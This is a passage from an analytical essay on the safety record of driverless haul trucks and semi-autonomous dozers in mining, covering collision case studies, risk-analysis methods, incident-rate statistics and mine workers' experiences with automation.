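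A similar restart put a person in danger at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) describes the incident without naming the mine. Communications failed while a driverless truck was in position to reverse towards an excavator for loading. The excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. While the operator was on the way back, communications returned and the truck started reversing. The operator could not move the excavator's boom out of the way in time, and the truck hit the digging arm, damaging a hydraulic cylinder. The operator was unhurt.

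*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, identifies the mine and dates the collision to "August last year". That means August 2023, because the inspectorate's periodical covers that month and the magazine first reported the collision on 10 November 2023, in *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine*. It was the first collision between a driverless truck and an excavator in Australia that the magazine knew of, and possibly the first anywhere. Mines cannot keep driverless and staffed machines apart at the excavator, because the excavator still needs an operator.

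The state's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, told the magazine that the equipment had no defects and that mine operators were responsible for having effective procedures. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union called the collision "a failure in safety systems", wanted the law changed, and argued that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground in the area. These positions are compatible, because a truck without a defect can still be part of an unsafe system if nothing checks where the excavator operator is before the truck moves.

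At both mines the trucks stopped safely when they lost contact, and the collisions happened after contact returned. Restarting is harder to make safe than stopping. During a stoppage people get out of their cabs, approach machines and park vehicles in new places, so a truck's last instruction may no longer be safe to carry out. The inspectorate therefore asked mines whether an alarm sounds before a restart and whether somebody first confirms by radio that nearby operators are ready. It also suggested equipping excavators to detect when the operator is out of the seat.

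### Confusion over modes

In the near miss of December 2019, two stopped trucks drove off as workers were boarding them. The incident also began with a communications fault, but the workers' main mistake was not realising that the trucks were in exception mode. One worker, who had just reached the cab, braked and switched the truck to manual. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

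WorkSafe WA found that the workers had not noticed the lights that show a truck's mode. Earlier network trouble at the mine may have made them less wary. The regulator also pointed out that the network had little backup, that staff could override functions the designers intended as critical safety controls, and that the trucks could not detect a person about to climb aboard. It told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable from the ground. It also suggested that mines consider moving stranded trucks by remote control so nobody has to board them.

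Workers can also take over a truck without meaning to. In June 2014 an employee was riding in a driverless truck to calibrate it and apparently switched it to manual by accident. Fifteen seconds later, with nobody steering, the truck ran up onto the ridge of earth beside the road. Better training might have prevented some of these mistakes, but it is also a design problem if a person can knock a control into another mode or if people overlook a light in an emergency.

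### One person supervising several machines

At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, a supervisor in a trailer supervised a group of semi-autonomous dozers. The mine had one in 2015, three in 2017 and four from 2018. On 27 May 2019, a trainee was supervising three working dozers with an experienced operator alongside. The main screen showed four camera views from the dozer the supervisor had selected, with small pictures from the others down the side.

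The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) reconstructs the accident. Each dozer pushed earth along its own strip of ground, called a slot, then reversed to start again. A staffed excavator was working behind the slots, pulling loose rock off the pit wall. A ridge of earth was supposed to separate it from the dozers.

After a meal break, the excavator operator and the people supervising the dozers discussed the afternoon's work but not where each dozer was. The excavator operator believed that all three had moved to the southern end, but one was still working further north, in slot 16. The excavator worked south past the end of the ridge and entered that slot, facing the wall, with its back to the dozer. A pile of excavated dirt had blocked the operator's view.

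At about 1.40pm the trainee was watching one of the southern dozers. Another one nearby stopped pushing, so the trainee selected it and began to look for the fault. Meanwhile, the dozer in slot 16 reversed into the excavator and pushed it about 1.5 metres into the base of the wall. The dozer kept reversing because it had not reached its programmed coordinates, and it struck the excavator several more times. The excavator operator tried to call for help, but the radio channel was busy. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Dozer and excavator collision* (2019) notes that the operator had no other means of stopping the dozer. The dozer stopped by itself after about 14 seconds, once its tracks had been slipping for five seconds. The operator was uninjured but needed help to get out because the collision had damaged the ladder.

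The pictures from slot 16 were on the supervisor's screen, but they were small and the supervisor was busy with another machine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick thought it understandable that the supervisor had not seen the collision coming. Adding dozers had given one person more to notice, and the mine had not considered in its risk assessment whether the larger fleet needed additional protection.

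Several other protections were missing that day. The excavator did not have the tracking system that the dozers used, and a damaged sensor had disabled its other tracking system, so neither the dozers nor the supervisor could detect its position. Nobody had set up the overview cameras, and their picture shared a screen with another program. Supervisors had inspected the area that morning without identifying the gap in the ridge. The mine had trained its workers inconsistently in the current procedures.

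The mine's risk assessment had identified a stronger protection, collision avoidance equipment, but the mine considered it not "reasonably practicable", the legal test for whether a safety measure is required. The regulator's preliminary investigation found no material breach of safety law. Within months of the collision, the mine fitted the excavator with a system that warns when a dozer comes within 25 metres and stops the dozer at 20 metres. It also required everyone entering the area to carry a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 metres.

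The owner of a closed site can require such equipment on every vehicle and every person who enters, which nobody could do for the pedestrians and drivers around a robotaxi. This is an advantage of starting autonomous machines on private land, but Wilpinjong's owner could have set this requirement before the accident and did not.

### Accidents without a broken part

In October 2018 a driverless truck stopped on a ramp at a Western Australian pit, and the mine set up a single lane for other trucks to get past it. A worker came to recover the stopped truck, started it and drove up the ramp into the path of a passing driverless truck, and the two collided. After a restart, a truck's equipment takes some time to begin broadcasting its position, so the passing truck had no information about the one pulling out. The worker had no indication of this delay and could not see the passing truck coming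 up from behind. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say that every component functioned as intended.

They put the December 2019 boarding near miss in the same category. The communications trailer had failed, but the trucks stopped and restarted as their designers intended.

Engineers have trouble foreseeing such accidents with the usual methods of risk analysis. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they list a system's components, ask how each could fail, and estimate how likely and how serious each failure would be. They then make the worst failures less likely or add a backup. For the ramp collision, they would ask what happens if the position broadcast fails. But the broadcast was working and just started a little later than the worker needed it. A list of component failures has no obvious place for that delay, and making every component more reliable would not have prevented the collision.

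Systems-based methods start from how people and machines control one another. Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend adding two of them to the conventional techniques. One, Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience, examines the ways people might carry out a task, including the shortcuts they may take under pressure. The other is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

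Analysts begin an STPA by listing the losses people want to avoid, such as a truck hitting a worker. They then draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back. For every command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, leave it out, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for reasons a person or a computer might give or omit a command in one of these dangerous ways, including a mistaken belief about the state of the system.

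For the boarding near miss, one command the analysts would examine is deactivating a light vehicle. This is usually harmless, but it is dangerous if the vehicle is the only thing keeping a truck stopped and somebody is standing next to that truck. The analysts would then ask why a person might do it anyway. One answer is that people in the pit had no clear information about why the trucks had stopped. Remedies could include suspending every truck before anyone approaches it, or requiring confirmation from the ground before a restart. For the ramp collision, the dangerous command is driving off too early, which the mine could prevent by keeping the brakes on until the truck is broadcasting its position.

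These examples have the benefit of hindsight, and there is limited evidence that systems-based methods work better in practice. Hassall and colleagues, whom Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite, tried two traditional and two systems-based methods on mining automation. They found hazardous interactions between people and machines with all four, but each method had different weaknesses, so they suggested combining methods. Better analysis also does little good if a mine ignores the result, as at Wilpinjong, where conventional risk assessment had already identified the right equipment.

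These accidents also make it hard to interpret a company's statement that its autonomous system did not fail, because every part may have worked even if the operation was unsafe. Machine learning would add another difficulty. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite a warning by Cummings that systems using it can fail in unexpected ways and require new engineering processes. Today's haul trucks mostly follow fixed rules, so their accident record provides little evidence about such failures.

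### British Columbia up to 2026

The Western Australian analysis stops in May 2021, before most of today's driverless trucks began work. More recent evidence comes from British Columbia, where the government publishes a sentence or two about each incident that mines report. The *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (Government of British Columbia, 2026) for the week to 1 March lists 24 incidents, six of which involved autonomous equipment. In five of them, a truck slid. One loaded truck spun 180 degrees and slid about 75 metres before it stopped in its own lane, and two other trucks came to rest in the oncoming lane. In the sixth, an unauthorised vehicle entered an autonomous zone without the required protection.

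That was an unusually bad week. The table covers 18 weekly summaries from August 2025 to August 2026 and includes every incident whose heading or description mentions autonomous equipment.

| Period | Weeks counted | All incidents | Autonomous equipment | Slides by autonomous trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–17 August 2025 | 1 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| 22 December – 4 January | 2 | 35 | 9 | 8 |
| 19 January – 1 February | 2 | 28 | 3 | 2 |
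| 16 February – 1 March | 2 | 43 | 9 | 6 |
| 2–29 March | 4 | 63 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 March – 12 April | 2 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 18–24 May | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 15–28 June | 2 | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| 6–12 July | 1 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 10–16 August 2026 | 1 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 275 | 36 | 21 |

Autonomous equipment accounted for 13% of the incidents, and more than half of those were slides. In 13 of the 21 slides, the truck ended up in the oncoming lane. At least 13 of the trucks that slid were empty, perhaps because trucks usually go down into the pit empty.

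The 13% is not an accident rate, because the summaries leave out how many driverless trucks the province has and how many hours they worked. They also leave out which mines the incidents happened at, so all 36 could have come from one or two mines. The 18 weeks cover only about a third of the year. Ten of them fell between late December and the end of March, and 18 of the 21 slides happened in those ten. Slides would probably make up a smaller proportion of incidents over a full year.

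Trucks with drivers also slide in winter. In the week ending 4 January, the Government of British Columbia listed five slides by haul trucks that it did not describe as autonomous and three by autonomous ones. In one week the following March, it listed four slides by other trucks and none by autonomous ones. These counts don't show which kind of truck slides more often, because they don't account for the size of each fleet.

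The headings are not a reliable guide either. Six of the 36 incidents appear under other headings, such as fire or "out of control". The Government of British Columbia filed neither of the two incidents from one week in August 2025 under autonomous equipment. One was a tyre that burst so loudly that the operator of a nearby water truck needed first aid for a headache and ear and neck pain. This is the only injury mentioned in the descriptions of the 36 incidents.

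The 15 incidents that were not slides included three burst tyres and three fires, which could happen to any haul truck. In three more, a truck left its lane or path for reasons that the summaries do not give. Two of those were in August 2026, so road ice is an unlikely cause. In July a driverless truck rolled backwards about 34 metres and damaged another one. The Government of British Columbia reminded mines in that week's summary that they must have safe work procedures for emerging technologies, including autonomous machines.

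People kept entering places where the system did not protect them. Three vehicles drove in autonomous zones without the required safeguards, including one belonging to a contractor under escort. The Government of British Columbia reports that in December 2025, six years after the boarding near miss in Western Australia, a worker who lubricates the trucks boarded a driverless one without the required protection.

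Two incidents in the week to 28 June 2026 could easily have been worse. An empty driverless truck slid on a ramp beside a grader, spun 180 degrees and stopped in the opposite lane. At an intersection, a light vehicle drove into the path of a loaded driverless truck, which stopped about three metres away, according to the Government of British Columbia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warned in 2023 that a death was plausible if a driver pulled out in front of a driverless truck and the truck then lost traction.

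## Are driverless trucks safer than driven ones?

Judging whether driverless trucks are safer than driven ones requires incident rates, not just accident descriptions. An incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, usually a million truck hours. The available comparisons all favour driverless trucks, by about 10% to about 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what people counted and which trucks or mines they compared.

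### Two results from one mine

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) compared driverless trucks with driven ones at Jimblebar. The mine went from driven to fully driverless haulage during the study, so both kinds of truck ran in the same pit under the same employer. Pascoe had helped introduce and run a driverless system, and described a 2020 doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, as the first study of its kind. The thesis appeared twelve years after the first commercial driverless fleets.

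The researchers took incident reports for the financial years 2014 to 2018 from the mine's own database. The reports had few useful categories, so they went through 1,223 of them to decide whether a haul truck was involved, whether a person or the system was in control, and what had gone wrong. They found 998 truck incidents, 566 with driven trucks and 432 with driverless ones.

One result is a steep fall in the rate for the whole mine.

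| Financial year | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million truck hours | 589 | 858 | 724 | 540 | 51 |

Haight and Burgess-Limerick report this as a fall of more than 90%, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite Jimblebar as an example of driverless trucks' "markedly lower" collision risk. But each yearly rate combines driven and driverless trucks and covers every kind of truck incident, including drivers' sore backs. The rates show how the mine changed over time, whatever the cause. Jimblebar had only begun operating in 2013, so some early problems would probably have eased anyway.

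The timing of the improvement is also odd, because nearly all of it came in the final year. The rate rose by almost half in the second year, and by 2017 it was only 8% below where it had started. Perhaps the mine became much safer once the last drivers left their cabs, but a change in how staff recorded incidents or counted hours could also have caused the sudden drop.

For the other result, the researchers divided each kind of truck's incidents by its own hours. Driven trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks 866, a difference of about 10%. This comparison is direct, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. With these counts, a 95% confidence interval for the driverless rate runs from 21% below the driven rate to 1% above it. The real uncertainty is larger because incidents cluster, as when several trucks slide on the same wet afternoon.

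The two results cannot both be right. An average over the whole period must lie between the lowest and highest yearly rates, but Pascoe and colleagues give an average of 921 for all trucks, higher than the rate in any year. They must have used different incident counts or different hours for the two results. The averages fit the rest of the paper better, since 998 incidents at that rate imply 1.08 million hours and the researchers mention a total of just over a million. The 90% fall is therefore less reliable, although it is the figure that later publications have repeated.

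### What the mine counted

A total rate counts a sore shoulder the same as a collision, so rates by type of incident are more informative. The rates in the next table are based on about 585,000 hours for driven trucks and 499,000 for driverless ones, as implied by the published averages. The road-condition row overlaps with the others because the researchers classified hazards separately.

| Incident | Driven: number (per million hours) | Driverless: number (per million hours) |
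|---|---|---|
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 (233) | 3 (6) |
| Contact between the truck and another machine | 135 (231) | 33 (66) |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 (127) | 0 |
| Road conditions were the hazard | 32 (55) | 116 (233) |
| Truck left its assigned lane | no such category | 190 (381) |
| System detected a possible collision with a machine | no such category | 135 (271) |

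Injuries fell by 97%. Drivers had mostly hurt their backs, shoulders and necks from long hours in the seat, rough roads and heavy rocks landing in the tray. With nobody in the cab, these injuries disappear. The three remaining injuries were to people looking after the trucks. One person hurt a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, another was injured during a test when a truck's retarder (a form of brake) engaged suddenly, and a technician put a hand into a spinning lidar that looked stationary.

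Reported contacts with other machines fell by about 70%. Many of these contacts are excavators hitting a truck's tray. A driver who feels the jolt is likely to report it, but a light knock to a driverless truck may go unnoticed, so some of the fall may be due to missing reports. Failures to give way disappeared, which is easier to believe because the control system decides which truck goes first.

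Driverless trucks had about four times as many incidents per hour involving road conditions as driven trucks did. This is some evidence that they lose traction more often, although drivers may not report short slides that they recover from. The control system compares a driverless truck's position with its planned path, so it can detect small departures that nobody would notice in a driven truck.

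More than three-quarters of the driverless incidents were lane departures, collision warnings or sudden stops for an object. Without those three categories, the driverless rate drops to about 186 per million hours, 81% below the rate for driven trucks. Excluding them all overstates the driverless advantage, because some lane departures were long slides that a driver would have reported. Still, the same database can show a driverless rate 10% or 80% lower, depending on how one treats events that only a computer would record.

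The researchers also nearly missed many of the driverless incidents, because the mine had filed a large share of them under financial impact. Their first search covered health and safety records, and it failed to find incidents they already knew about. A company that counted only incidents filed under safety would miss such cases, and its driverless trucks would look safer than they were.

### What Rio Tinto and BHP report

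Rio Tinto gave Haight and Burgess-Limerick its own counts of collision near misses. Its mines with driverless trucks had about 0.27 near misses per million truck hours, and its mines with driven trucks had 2.76, about ten times as many. About half of the company's surface mines use driverless trucks, and most of those are in Australia. As Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn, the comparison is therefore partly between Australian mines and mines in other countries, where roads, weather, training and reporting habits may differ.

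The driverless rate must also be based on very few events, unless Rio Tinto combined many years. Even if all 305 of the company's driverless trucks in GlobalData's 2025 count ran every hour of the year, a rate of 0.27 near misses per million hours would mean less than one a year. If managers reclassified two or three events, the tenfold gap could shrink considerably.

Definitions affect the reported rates even more. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the system detected a possible collision with another machine 271 times per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's near-miss rate. Rio Tinto's trucks are surely not a thousand times safer than BHP's, so Rio Tinto must be counting only a small, more serious class of event, and someone has to decide which events belong in it.

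BHP has made two similar claims. Brandon Craig, the head of its Western Australian iron ore business, said in AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* that autonomous trucks had led to 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at the company's non-autonomous mines. BHP counted the incidents itself, and Craig did not say whether it had adjusted the figure for hours or tonnes. The similar 70% fall in machine contacts within Jimblebar makes the 75% more believable, but the other mines have different layouts and safety records.

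The second claim is a before-and-after comparison. AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to ‘eliminate’ fatalities* quotes Laura Tyler, BHP's chief technical officer, as saying that potentially fatal near misses involving vehicles fell by 90% where the company had automated trucks at Jimblebar and Newman. Tyler gave no dates, hours or number of events. Both executives were defending an expensive programme, which is a reason to want the underlying counts but not to assume their claims are false.

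Other safety measures came in at the same time as driverless trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that events with fatal potential fell by 65% across BHP's Western Australian iron ore mines between the 2018 and 2022 financial years. Craig partly credited automation, but also mentioned a programme to prevent collisions between mobile machines. Many of the trucks at these mines still had drivers in 2022, so driverless haulage probably accounts for only part of the fall. A before-and-after comparison at one automated mine would also include the effect of any such programme there.

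Removing the driver also changes how incidents are reported, which can bias a safety comparison in either direction. Mining Magazine, in an article sponsored by a company that sells the technology, notes that mines with driven trucks rely on drivers to report near misses. Drivers may not report their own mistakes, whereas a driverless truck records what happened. This would make driven trucks look safer than they are. But if two driverless trucks nearly collide, a manager may reasonably decide that nobody could have died and leave the event out of a count of potentially fatal near misses. The count would then fall even if the trucks came just as close to hitting each other and to hitting a supervisor's light vehicle.

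### What a record without deaths can show

There appear to be no publicly known deaths attributed to driverless haul trucks anywhere. The evidence is fairly strong for Western Australia up to May 2021, because Haight and Burgess-Limerick reviewed the state's incident summaries and mention no deaths. It is much weaker for China, where most of the trucks work and Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no detailed accident accounts. A death at a Chinese mine could have gone unreported, or a short news item might have omitted that the truck was driverless.

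On 24 July 2026, a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at Peak Downs, a Queensland coal mine owned by a joint venture between BHP and Mitsubishi, killing one worker and critically injuring another. Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) does not state whether the truck had a driver, so we cannot tell from it whether this death belongs in the count.

If there really have been no deaths, how much this proves depends on the hours worked. If fatal incidents happen at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of none in N hours is e^(−rN). That chance falls below 5% once rN exceeds about 3, so after N hours without a death, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/N. The true rate may be much lower, but the absence of deaths cannot establish that.

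Caterpillar reports no lost-time injuries (injuries that keep someone off work) in 90 million miles of driverless haulage, according to OpenAutonomy (2025), an industry site. If the trucks averaged 10 miles an hour, including loading and waiting, they worked about 9 million hours. The upper limit on the rate of fatal incidents is then 3 divided by 9 million, or one per 3 million hours.

Driven trucks are already safer than that. Western Australia had five fatal haul truck incidents between 2000 and 2012, according to a government count that Pascoe and colleagues cite. The number of trucks is a guess, but if an average of 1,000 each worked 6,000 hours a year, drivers put in 78 million hours over the 13 years, or about 16 million hours per fatal incident. With 2,000 trucks, it would be about 31 million.

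The next table applies these two rates to larger driverless fleets. Fleet counts imply about 7,000 truck-years outside China from May 2021 to July 2026 and about 8,000 in China up to mid-2026. Each truck-year again counts as 6,000 hours.

| Driverless trucks | Hours | 95% upper limit if nobody died | Fatal incidents expected at the driven rate | Chance of none at the driven rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
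| Caterpillar's | 9 million | 1 per 3 million hours | 0.3–0.6 | 56–75% |
| All outside China | 42 million | 1 per 14 million hours | 1.3–2.7 | 7–26% |
| All, including China | 92 million | 1 per 31 million hours | 2.9–5.9 | 0.3–5% |

Caterpillar's clean record is almost no evidence that driverless trucks reduce deaths, since a fleet of that size with drivers would probably have had none either. Its claim about lost-time injuries is more useful because such injuries are much more common. However, the claim covers only injuries attributed to the autonomous vehicles, so it might exclude a technician's shoulder strain from refuelling a truck.

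Outside China, the lack of deaths is encouraging but could still be luck. Some of the 42 million hours come from trucks that were equipped for automation but still had drivers. The record is strong evidence only if the Chinese hours are included, and the absence of deaths is least certain for those hours. One unreported death would raise the upper limit on the death rate for the world's fleet to about one per 19 million hours, which is no longer clearly better than the rate for driven trucks. Chinese trucks are also smaller, and an Australian death rate from 2000 to 2012 may be a poor guide to how dangerous they would be with drivers today.

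### How much of the benefit is established?

Driverless haulage clearly protects the people who used to drive the trucks, even if the software drives no better than a person. On a night shift in August 2018, a driver in Western Australia lost control of a fully loaded truck on a ramp and died when it crashed into a ridge of earth, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*. The same crash with an empty cab would have destroyed a truck without killing anyone.

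The benefit to everyone else in the pit is less certain. The Jimblebar data and both companies' figures suggest that driverless trucks probably hit other machines less often, and a reduction of half or more is plausible. But the trucks may also slide more often on wet roads, which would endanger people in water carts, graders and light vehicles. No published rate isolates the risk to these people, and there is not yet good evidence on whether fewer of them will die.

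*A Simulation-Based Risk Assessment Model for Comparative Analysis of Collisions* (Goli, Moniri-Morad and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to compare driverless and driven trucks without waiting for accidents. A simulation's results can only be as good as its assumptions about how often drivers err, sensors fail and roads turn slippery, and those assumptions also need real incident data.

Mines already hold most of the data an independent researcher would need to compare driverless trucks with driven ones. For each mine and month, the researcher would need the hours that each kind of truck worked, the hours that people spent near them, and every collision, slide and near miss, including those filed as financial losses. The researcher would define these events the same way for both kinds of truck and grade each event by how badly it could have hurt someone nearby, even if no one was there.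 Comparing mines before and after they automated, and against similar mines that kept their drivers over the same years, would help separate the effect of driverless trucks from that of other safety programmes.

Such data would now build up quickly. If each of the roughly 7,800 driverless trucks running in mid-2026 averages 6,000 hours a year, together they work about 47 million. At that fleet size, two years of complete reporting would cover as many hours as the whole record so far, and would count deaths in Xinjiang the same way as deaths in Western Australia.

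## How do mine workers deal with machines that drive themselves?

Interviews with 25 employees at one Western Australian mine give the fullest public account of how people in the pit see the trucks and how their own habits have changed, which incident counts leave out. *The experiences of mineworkers interacting with driverless trucks* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) reports what they said about risk, trust and teamwork, and *From truck driver to systems engineer* (Pascoe, 2023) describes how their jobs changed. The mine was almost certainly BHP's Jimblebar, because the interviews and the incident study of Jimblebar both belong to a thesis about a single site.

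About 450 people there worked with the trucks. The researchers chose interviewees from each kind of job, including controllers, technicians who recover stranded trucks, builders who maintain the digital map, and operators of staffed machines. The interviews ran from January 2018 to February 2019 and lasted 45 to 90 minutes each. Interviewees answered two questions with a score out of 10. Their median trust in the trucks was 9. Their median confidence in redirecting a truck or overriding its obstacle detection was at least 9 in every role but one. They also answered five yes-or-no questions, as follows.

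| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Has automation introduced new hazards and risks? | 17 | 8 |
| Have you seen a truck do something you did not anticipate? | 12 | 13 |
| Did your trust change after an incident or a surprise? | 3 | 22 |
| Does the system tell you adequately what mode or function a truck is in? | 24 | 1 |
| Has a truck done something different from what you instructed? | 9 | 16 |

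Most of the workers saw new hazards but still thought the mine was safer than it had been with drivers. Several remembered human drivers turning in front of their light vehicles, and one said a driver five hours past the last coffee break might be thinking about fishing. A driverless truck does not get tired, and its path appears on a screen.

Sixteen of the 25 said that people caused incidents with driverless trucks. Some trusted the trucks more after an incident, once somebody had explained that the truck had only followed its instructions. This is too generous to the system, because a truck that follows its instructions can still be dangerous if the instructions are easy to get wrong. The near-unanimous answer about modes also deserves some doubt, because ten months after the last interview, two workers in the same state tried to board trucks that were in exception mode and about to drive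 off.

The sample is only 25 people, so even if the researchers had picked them at random, the share of the whole workforce who saw new hazards could be anywhere from about 48% to 83%. The interviewer also worked at the mine and told the interviewees so, which may have made some of them more candid and others less. The sample also excludes anyone who had already left because they disliked the trucks.

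### New tasks and workarounds

The trucks gave the workers new tasks. Pascoe lists building the virtual mine, clearing objects that trucks have detected and calling trucks into the loading area. In all of these, workers have to improvise on site when something happens that the designers did not plan for.

When a driverless truck detects an object, it stops until a person checks the area and clears the object, which tells the system that the truck may continue. Several workers described trucks reversing over a windrow, the ridge of earth that marks the edge of a dump. Nobody had surveyed the windrow into the digital map, so the map allowed a dumping point behind it. The truck detected the windrow and stopped, but the worker couldn't tell from the warning that the windrow was the object. The worker looked for a rock between the truck and the windrow, saw nothing and cleared the object, and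 the truck drove over the windrow.

False alarms make this mistake more likely. The trucks at this mine also braked for birds. If 99 stops in 100 have a harmless cause, a worker who clears every one without looking will be right 99 times. Haight and Burgess-Limerick list such nuisance alarms among the reasons people fail to respond to real ones. When a worker cleared an object for one truck, that information was not passed to the others, so the next truck could stop for the same object.

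Other workarounds removed protections. To create a plan for a dump, some staff had to switch off all its exclusion zones, the areas that trucks may not enter, and then forgot to switch them back on. Workers also replaced physical barriers with virtual ones. When a truck with a driver broke down on a ramp, somebody would stay with it and put out cones, a barrier and probably a lighting plant. When a driverless truck broke down, staff drew a zone around it in the control system. The zone keeps other driverless trucks away but does little to protect a person who is not looking at a screen.

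Controllers also had to restrain the system, which favoured whichever excavator was moving the most material even when the day's plan called for something else. One worker described sending a truck from the fuel bay to a parking bay and watching it drive the same loop three times because old instructions were still in the queue. These problems are more nuisances than dangers, but they distract people who also have to watch for dangers.

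### Relying on the truck to stop

Over-trust means relying on a machine to act safely in situations it can't handle. The clearest suspected case occurred in January 2018, when a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres in front of a turning haul truck. No one has published the driver's explanation, so over-trust is an inference, but it seems unlikely that the driver didn't see the truck at that distance.

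The interviews make the inference more believable. Workers told Pascoe and colleagues that grader operators would work head-on towards an approaching truck until it stopped, and pull away at the last minute. The workers had not seen anyone do this to a truck with a human driver.

People learn from experience to rely on the trucks to stop. After cutting in front of a truck many times without harm, a driver starts to leave a smaller gap. But a driver who has only done this on dry roads hasn't learned how much room the truck needs on wet ones. A vehicle's braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its rate of deceleration. At 60 km/h, a truck that can brake at 3 metres per second squared needs about 46 metres to stop. If rain halves its grip, it needs about 93 metres.

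Better sensors would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because they would give people more reason to expect the truck to stop. A mine can use the trucks' recordings to find close passes and talk to the drivers before anyone is hurt. It could also teach people what the trucks cannot do. Western Australia's 2015 code of practice calls for training in recognising when the system is not operating as intended, but Pascoe and colleagues point out that the code does not mention trust or reliance.

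### Eyes on the screen

The site awareness screen is supposed to improve people's situation awareness, their grasp of what is around them and what will happen next. It can also take their eyes off the road. In January 2015 the driver of a light vehicle approached an intersection and saw the lights of a driverless truck. The driver looked at the screen for the truck's permission line, could not find it and zoomed out. By then the truck's headlights were turning towards the light vehicle. Both vehicles stopped 5 to 10 metres apart.

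In the near miss involving a screen between the front seats, the driver had seen the truck before looking down and was using the screen for its intended purpose. The vehicles stopped about four metres apart. Haight and Burgess-Limerick add that the near miss happened at a Y-shaped intersection, which the mine's traffic plan did not allow and which staff were already rebuilding.

At the mine where the interviews took place, workers described the opposite problem. Drivers rarely looked at their screens because they relied on the trucks to recognise their vehicles. But some intersections were marked only on the digital map, so a driver who ignored the screen would not know they were there. Telling drivers to watch the screen more would help them notice these intersections, but they would also spend more time looking away from the road. Marking every intersection on the ground and mounting the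 screen close to the driver's line of sight would help with both problems.

### Fewer people to notice a wet road

When trucks have no drivers to warn one another about slippery roads, someone else has to notice the rain. The system can show a controller that a truck's wheels are slipping, but only after the truck has lost grip.

Removing drivers could make a mine much less likely to hear about a slippery patch of road. Suppose each person on a haul circuit has a 10% chance of noticing the patch and reporting it. With 25 drivers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. With only five people left, in graders, water carts and light vehicles, it is 41%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that people notice things independently, which real drivers do not. Still, a mine that removes its drivers has to replace their warnings, whether with rain gauges,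 road inspections or automatic speed limits.

The same problem applies to fallen rocks, damaged roads and smoke from another truck, and it is familiar in other industries. In *A Multi-Industry Analysis of Human-Machine Systems*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) reviewed 182 works from 11 industries, of which aviation was the first to study how people work with automation. They argue that driverless haulage has removed people's exposure to the risks of driving trucks and transformed the risks that remain.

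### In the control room

Some of the drivers' work moved to the control room. One controller in Pascoe's thesis contrasted the job with running a mine where 40 drivers could think for themselves. With driverless trucks, one controller and one builder looked after an average of 25 trucks and planned all their work, which the controller called "relentless". The workload is also unpredictable, since a network fault, a slide and a breakdown can all happen at once.

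In *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, Chirgwin (2021) reports that controllers at several mines who had expected automation to make their work easier said it had become harder. Some went up to six hours without even a toilet break and stayed past the end of a 12-hour shift. They also had to write shift reports by hand, although the fleet system had recorded much of what happened.

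Communication adds to controllers' workload. They answer radios, telephones and people at the door, and a worker in the pit cannot tell whether the controller is already busy. Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who visited 10 mines in four countries, watched one controller become frustrated when a second radio call came in before the first request was finished. An experienced Australian trainer told them that burnout was common. Mines were short of controllers, so those who remained had more work and less time for training, which made them harder to keep.

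To select new operators, one Chilean mine interviewed more than 200 employees about their trust in automation, interest in the technology and willingness to retrain, and transferred 80 of them. Enthusiasm mattered more than age. The new operators trained on simulators and learned to recognise trouble early enough to stop the system.

People also lose skills they no longer practise. In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an automated system still needs a person to take over when something goes wrong, but gives that person less practice. Mines still need people to drive trucks by hand during maintenance and recovery. In February 2018 a worker at a Western Australian pit drove an autonomous truck a short distance and parked it, but it then rolled into a light vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think lost driving skill may have been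 the cause, but a single case is weak evidence.

The control room can be far from the mine. Rio Tinto monitors drills at several of its iron ore mines from Perth, and Australia's Mining Monthly reported that its fleet had 32 drills across seven sites. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched an operator in a Brisbane exhibition hall supervise dozers at a coal mine 600 miles away. Remote operators avoid dust, vibration and long journeys to the site. At one mine, drill operators also no longer had to travel half an hour each way to the canteen, and the drills kept working during lunch.

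Distance also causes problems. Controllers and field staff who deal with each other mostly by radio find it harder to build rapport, particularly if the controller has little experience in the pit. A controller in a city also cannot look out of the window to see whether it is raining at the mine.

### What happens to the drivers' jobs?

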